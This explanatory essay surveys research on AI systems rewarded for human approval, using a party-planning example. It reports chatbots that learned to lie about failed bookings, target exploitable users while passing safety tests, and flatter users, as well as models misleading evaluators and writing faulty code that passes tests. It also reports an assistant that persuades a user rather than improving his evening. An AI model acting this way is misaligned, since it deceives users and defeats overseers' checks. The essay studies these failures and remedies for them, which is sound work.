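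Even a sincere assistant could go wrong if it searched too hard for the plan that best fits its concept of enjoyment. Suppose it judges nearly every plan for the party correctly and never rates an ordinary one above 8 out of 10, but because of a gap in its concept, one plan in 10,000 gets a 10 even though Ben would hate the evening. If the assistant picks the best of ten plans, the chance that they include one of these is about 0.1%. If it searches through 100,000, it is almost certain to find one and choose it. The concept is the same in both cases, and an examiner who tested it on a few hundred typical parties would probably find no fault with it.

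How much this matters depends on what the assistant does with the concept. A chatbot that suggests a few ideas for Saturday is close to the first case. An agent is closer to the second if it designs the evening from scratch, tests variations against its own prediction of Ben's reaction and keeps whatever scores highest. More capable models may leave fewer gaps, but they can also search more widely for the ones that remain. An assistant that asked Ben's friends what he likes and then chose among a few ordinary evenings would be much less likely to find those gaps.

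## What goes wrong when a system is rewarded for what people feel or believe?

An assistant whose reward depends on Ben's opinion of the party can increase its reward by giving him a better party or by changing his opinion. Suppose the reward is the score out of 10 that Ben gives the party the next day, and the assistant can chat with him before he scores it.

| What the assistant does | How much Ben enjoyed the party | Ben's rating |
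|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Improves the party | 7 | 7 |
| Persuades him afterwards that it was wonderful | 5 | 9 |

The assistant gets the most reward by persuading Ben, although this made his evening no better. In the earlier smile calculation, the assistant gained by making Ben's smile a poor guide to his feelings. Here Ben means what he says, so even a perfect lie detector wouldn't flag his rating. Rewarding his enjoyment on the night would prevent this trick, but the assistant could still drug the punch, a small version of the forced bliss that Byrnes worries about.

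Persuasion can also fail. Suppose Ben gives a 9 if it works, but a 3 if he notices and resents it. If it works with probability p, the average rating is 3 + 6p, which is higher than 7 only when p is above two thirds. A clumsy assistant therefore gets a higher rating by improving the party. If it learns to understand Ben well enough, the same reward can lead it to manipulate him instead.

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models can deliberately produce beliefs in others. Their tasks reverse the Sally and Anne test. The model has to make characters hold certain beliefs by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms, rather than by talking to them. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the 40 human participants. Models and people both found true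 beliefs easier to produce than false ones, because a false belief requires hiding something. Slater and colleagues find this encouraging, but it is a weak safeguard, since a false opinion of the party earns the same reward as a true one.

### Learning to please simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot learns from its users' ratings. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. In each round, it talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave some replies a thumbs up and others a thumbs down. Training then made replies like those rated thumbs up more likely and replies like those rated thumbs down less likely, and the next round began with the updated chatbot.

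In one set of conversations, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate it badly if it admitted the error. It learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to discourage people from taking the trip, such as by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. When users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to encourage people who wanted support for taking drugs or stealing. It learned all these behaviors in only a few rounds of training.

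At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. In the conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues then made most users sensible and a few exploitable. Even when just 2% were exploitable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else good advice. The descriptions originally hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such hints.

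Targeting also made the problem hard to detect. After training with 2% exploitable users, the chatbot's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity were no worse than before. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved some scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. Another remedy was to have a second model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, but it learned to discourage the trip instead, which is harder to spot.

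When the researchers had the trained chatbot write out its reasoning, it usually justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. So neither the reasoning nor the test scores would have been a reliable warning.

Williams and colleagues used artificial users and designed their weaknesses, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward a chatbot for harmful advice. It does show that a chatbot can learn through training to identify such users without being instructed to, even when there are few of them.

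### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, much more flattering. The updated model also encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes.

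The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results, and none of its release checks tested for flattery. The trial was poorly suited to detecting flattery because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. Ana would have the same problem if she tried to find out whether the assistant had been manipulating Ben by asking him how much he liked the party.

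### Convincing people of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied beliefs about facts they could check. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Then they asked people to judge whether the outputs were correct.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on the general preferences of people comparing chatbots, and the other on people's judgements of answers to this kind of question. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

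| Task and reward | Change in approval by evaluators | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

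The models' accuracy barely improved. Instead, the first model learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers, and the second learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and weren't careless, but they had only three minutes to check an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 words or word fragments, and ten minutes to check a program. They might have caught more of the errors with more time.

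Nobody told these models to mislead anyone, and they did not need an explicit plan for what the evaluator should think, because training can select whatever arguments work. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) makes a related claim in its title. So rewarding an assistant for Ben's opinion is not necessarily safe, even if the assistant has a poor theory of mind. A better theory of mind would let it work out what will persuade him without many rounds of trial and error.

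### How much of the flattery comes from reward?

Flattery has other sources besides rewards for approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through training, in which each model learned to predict text, then imitated example answers, and then learned from people's preferences. The researchers tested whether the models dropped correct answers when challenged, echoed users' opinions, and flattered people who asked for advice.

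In all nine combinations of model and test, the model's score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterwards. Preference training increased flattery in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This fits Murthy and colleagues' finding that the starting model mattered more than the preference data. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose much more during the last training stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, than during preference training.

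These results are evidence that not all flattery comes from human preferences. They don't contradict the experiment by Williams and colleagues, whose chatbot learned repeatedly from reactions to its own latest replies. Rewards used to train earlier models could also influence the example answers. OpenAI says existing models write some of the examples it uses at this stage. If those models flatter people, the new one may learn to do the same.

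People do not always prefer flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in three preference datasets, the preferred answers were on average only somewhat more validating than the rejected ones. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing was the right thing to do.

Even a small bias can matter, though, if training pushes hard enough. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that a reward model can learn from such comparisons that agreement is good, and that further training then amplifies the effect. In a common version of RLHF, a penalty λ discourages the model from moving away from its original behaviour. The best solution then satisfies:

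New odds of flattery = old odds × exp(extra reward for flattery ÷ λ)

Suppose 10% of a model's replies flatter the user, and such replies receive an extra 0.5 in reward. Training raises that share to 23% when λ is 0.5 and to 94% when λ is 0.1. The raters have the same slight preference for flattery in both cases, and the results differ only because a lower λ makes the training stronger.

### What people reward in practice

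*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with people. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. People can also prefer and trust such advice, so rewarding a model for high user ratings would encourage flattery.

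*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated method to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs up more often than average. A reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored the riskier ones higher.

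Among conversations that could distort someone's view of reality, the most common subject was what another person thought or felt. Some users became convinced that they knew a romantic interest's hidden feelings. Ana's situation is similar. If she asks her assistant whether Ben secretly resents her, the assistant cannot ask Ben, and she may reward it for confirming what she already suspects.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what happens next. The higher ratings may also reflect a settled wish to defer to the assistant, which isn't always a mistake. But most users who had clearly adopted a false belief and acted on it still held it and did not express regret, so a system that relied on their complaints would have received few.

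### Ignoring effects that pass through a mind

One formal remedy is to stop the assistant from gaining anything by changing Ben's beliefs. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from parts of the world that they call delicate. A delicate thing is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberately influencing it, and a person's political beliefs are an example. They propose scoring an action as if the delicate part had stayed as it would have been under some default action:

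Score of action a = expected reward if the agent does a, with the delicate part as it would be under the default

In their example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path would earn 10, but someone is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Under the new score, the person's position counts as fixed, so the agent gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. The agent can still respond to changes it didn't cause, so it takes the short path if the person falls in by accident.

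At the party, the result depends on which effects the designer blocks.

| Plan | Ordinary score | Ignoring all effects through Ben's mind | Ignoring only what the assistant tells Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Improve the party | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Persuade Ben afterwards | 9 | 5 | 5 |

If the designer blocks every effect that passes through Ben's mind, the assistant has no reason to persuade him, but it also has no reason to improve the party, because a better party raises his rating only if he enjoys it. A designer can bar a film recommender from influencing users' political beliefs, but the party is meant to affect Ben's state of mind.

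Blocking only what the assistant tells Ben gives the right answer here. But the assistant could ask the other guests to keep telling him what a wonderful evening it is, and their remarks would count as part of the party. The same block would stop the assistant from getting credit for reassuring Ben when he worries that nobody wants him there. To decide what to block, the designer has to know which ways of affecting Ben are acceptable.

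The score also requires an estimate of what Ben would have thought if the assistant had acted differently. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone generally cannot establish this when effects unfold over several steps, so the estimate also needs further assumptions or a simulation. An assistant would need a fairly good model of Ben to calculate how much credit to exclude from its score.

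A system with no incentive to influence people can still influence them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender system, where users grew fonder of whatever topics they saw. The method slowed the change in users' tastes but did not stop it, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The method is safe only if side effects on the delicate part, such as users' tastes, are unlikely to be harmful. Flattery could be such a side effect, since a model that learned to flatter from example answers may keep flattering Ben even without an incentive to do so.

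### When the assistant can change what Ben wants

So far, the assistant has changed what Ben thinks about one evening. It could also change his tastes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents a person's reward function as R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ, which changes the reward function used to judge later actions.

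Suppose Ben rates quiet dinners 6 and karaoke nights 2. After one karaoke night, he would rate karaoke 9 and quiet dinners 1. Left alone, he would keep having quiet dinners. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and the table shows how each applies to Ben's next four evenings.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What the assistant arranges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
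| Real-time reward | Ben's at the start of each evening | Karaoke | It pays to change him if there is enough time to benefit |
| Final reward | Ben's at the end | Karaoke | It pays to change him even for a single evening |
| Initial reward | Ben's at the beginning | Quiet dinners | It holds him to old preferences if he later changes his mind |
| Natural shifts | That of the person he would have become without the assistant | Quiet dinners | It gives no credit for helping him develop further |
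| Constrained real-time reward | Ben's each evening, but the plan must not alter how his tastes develop | Quiet dinners | It often rules out nearly everything |
| Myopic reward | Ben's this evening, ignoring the future | Quiet dinners | It can't plan, and tricks that work at once still pay |
| Privileged reward | That of whichever Ben the designer considers right | Depends on the choice | Someone has to make the choice |
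| Unambiguous improvement | Every possible Ben must find the plan at least as good as doing nothing | Quiet dinners | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Under real-time reward, four karaoke nights earn 2 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 29 and four quiet dinners earn 24. Over two evenings, the dinners would earn more, 12 to 11, so a shorter horizon protects Ben here. But a shorter horizon doesn't always help. A sensational headline gets a click at once but reduces the reader's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not.

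Carroll and colleagues show that a system can still have a reason to change Ben even if it judges everything by his original preferences. They adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes. The objectives based on natural shifts and on a privileged set of preferences can go wrong in the same way.

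Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the final-reward objective, because people judge a reply after it has affected them. Systems that recommend videos or posts by maximising clicks over time are closer to the real-time reward objective.

The last objective, their own proposal, is to avoid making a person worse off by the standards of any of that person's possible selves. It would let the assistant serve a better dessert, because both versions of Ben would like that. But the Ben who likes quiet dinners would object to any plan with karaoke, so the assistant could never introduce Ben to karaoke.

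Whether that is a loss depends on facts the numbers don't include. Suppose the assistant had instead steered Ben towards swimming lessons, and he was afraid of water. He dislikes the first lesson, but comes to love swimming and would not want to go back. The numbers can be the same as in the karaoke case, yet most people would now think the assistant had done him a favour, and the objectives that seemed to protect him would keep him from swimming. Carroll and colleagues make this general point and conclude that the mathematical structure may not be enough to identify the right objective. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a complete theory of how to do it.

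### Requiring truth and freedom

Teaching and comforting also work by changing minds. A teacher is supposed to change her pupils' beliefs, and a father should try to ease his daughter's fear after a nightmare. A ban on influence is therefore too broad. Requiring that the resulting beliefs be true and the attitudes freely formed seems more promising.

Slater and colleagues define some of their goals in this way. A true-belief goal, for example, might be that Liam believes Ava is in the break room and she is there. In the party example, the assistant's reward could be the lower of Ben's rating and his actual enjoyment, so improving the party would earn 7 and persuading him would earn 5. This works in theory, but someone has to know how much Ben enjoyed himself. His own account is no longer reliable once the assistant has talked to him, so Ana could at least ask him before that.

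Requiring the system to say only true things is also not enough. The chatbot that asked whether someone really wanted to visit New York in this weather said nothing false, and Ana's assistant could mislead Ben by showing him photographs of only the best ten minutes of the evening. A strict rule against creating false beliefs would also forbid a surprise party, which Ben would probably approve of.

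Sharma and colleagues add conditions about freedom. They define an interaction as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less authentic, or their actions less true to their values. An honest argument could change Ben's mind about karaoke without disempowering him, but constant pressure would disempower him. However, the researchers could not directly observe users' values, and an assistant that had to decide which of Ben's values were authentic would again have to choose among different Bens.

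Asking Ben whether he approves of the influence helps only in part. He may approve afterwards because the influence worked, or refuse the swimming lessons if the assistant asks him beforehand. The influence is much less worrying when he agrees to it beforehand, understands the method and can stop at any time, roughly as when someone hires a teacher or sees a therapist. Requiring this kind of consent rules out much secret manipulation, but also some small kindnesses that friends do without asking.

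### The case for keeping people out of the model

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that safety researchers put more work into powerful systems that model people as little as possible. Manipulating people would be much harder for a system that has no model of them.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is about checking a system's work. Suppose a system designs transport networks for a city, and human inspectors approve or reject each design. If 70% of the designs are good, and inspectors pass 90% of good designs and 20% of bad ones, an approved design is good with probability 0.63 ÷ 0.69, or about 0.91. If the system has also learned what impresses inspectors, they might pass 80% of its bad designs. The probability then falls to 0.63 ÷ 0.87, or about 0.72. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that a high mark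 is no longer good evidence of what the student knows.

But knowing about people may also improve the designs. If the system understands passengers well enough that 90% of its designs are good, the probability returns to about 0.91, even though inspectors still pass most of the bad ones. So the argument is strongest for tasks where knowledge of people adds little, such as proving theorems.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors. A mistake that reverses the sign of a goal about puzzles makes the system bad at puzzles, but one that reverses the sign of an accurate model of what people want makes the system work towards what they most want to avoid. Someone who wanted to threaten such a system would also know what it cares about.

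Another worry is that a detailed model of a person might itself have experiences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating such beings "mind crime." Ana's assistant might test thousands of possible parties on a simulated Ben, and if the simulation were detailed enough to feel boredom, the simulated Ben would find most of them unpleasant. Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that modelling people makes this more likely, not that ordinary predictions have this effect. An assistant can use the fact that Ben left the last two karaoke nights early to predict that he will dread another, without simulating the evening.

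Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge difficulties with their proposal. Even a transport network is for people, so it's hard to describe the task without describing them. Puzzles contain traces of the people who wrote them. A system that people supervise closely is also likely to learn about its supervisors. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a system trained in an artificial world would be less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Language models already learn from such material, so it is too late to prevent them from developing models of people.

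The proposal fails completely for Ana's goal, because her assistant has to represent Ben's enjoyment to choose a party for him. Without any model of people, it also could not avoid hurting him, since it could not predict what would hurt him.

*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) describes what people would give up without AI systems that understand their mental states. If someone asks for help with a tax return, a system that understands their intentions can tell whether they want an adviser, an explanation or a completed form. It can also adjust an explanation to what they already know, or respond more gently when they are upset. Street points out that these benefits depend on accuracy. A system that mistakes a complaint about a boss for a wish to resign could send a resignation letter.

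A system's ability to adapt to someone's state of mind can also harm them. Street cites evidence that models gave less accurate answers to users who seemed less knowledgeable. A system that can predict what will please a voter may stop challenging their biases, even though the voter wants to choose the best candidate. Empathetic replies may comfort a lonely person but also make them dependent. Street therefore calls for research on when such adaptation helps people and when it harms them.

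An assistant may not need every part of this ability to help with a party. It needs a good idea of what Ben enjoys to plan one, but it would need to know which arguments he finds hard to resist to win him over afterwards. These kinds of knowledge overlap, since knowing that Ben hates to disappoint Ana helps explain why he smiles politely and also shows how to pressure him. But developers could still limit how an assistant uses this knowledge. Ana's assistant, for example, could use it to choose the music and the guests, and leave Ana to ask Ben how the evening went.
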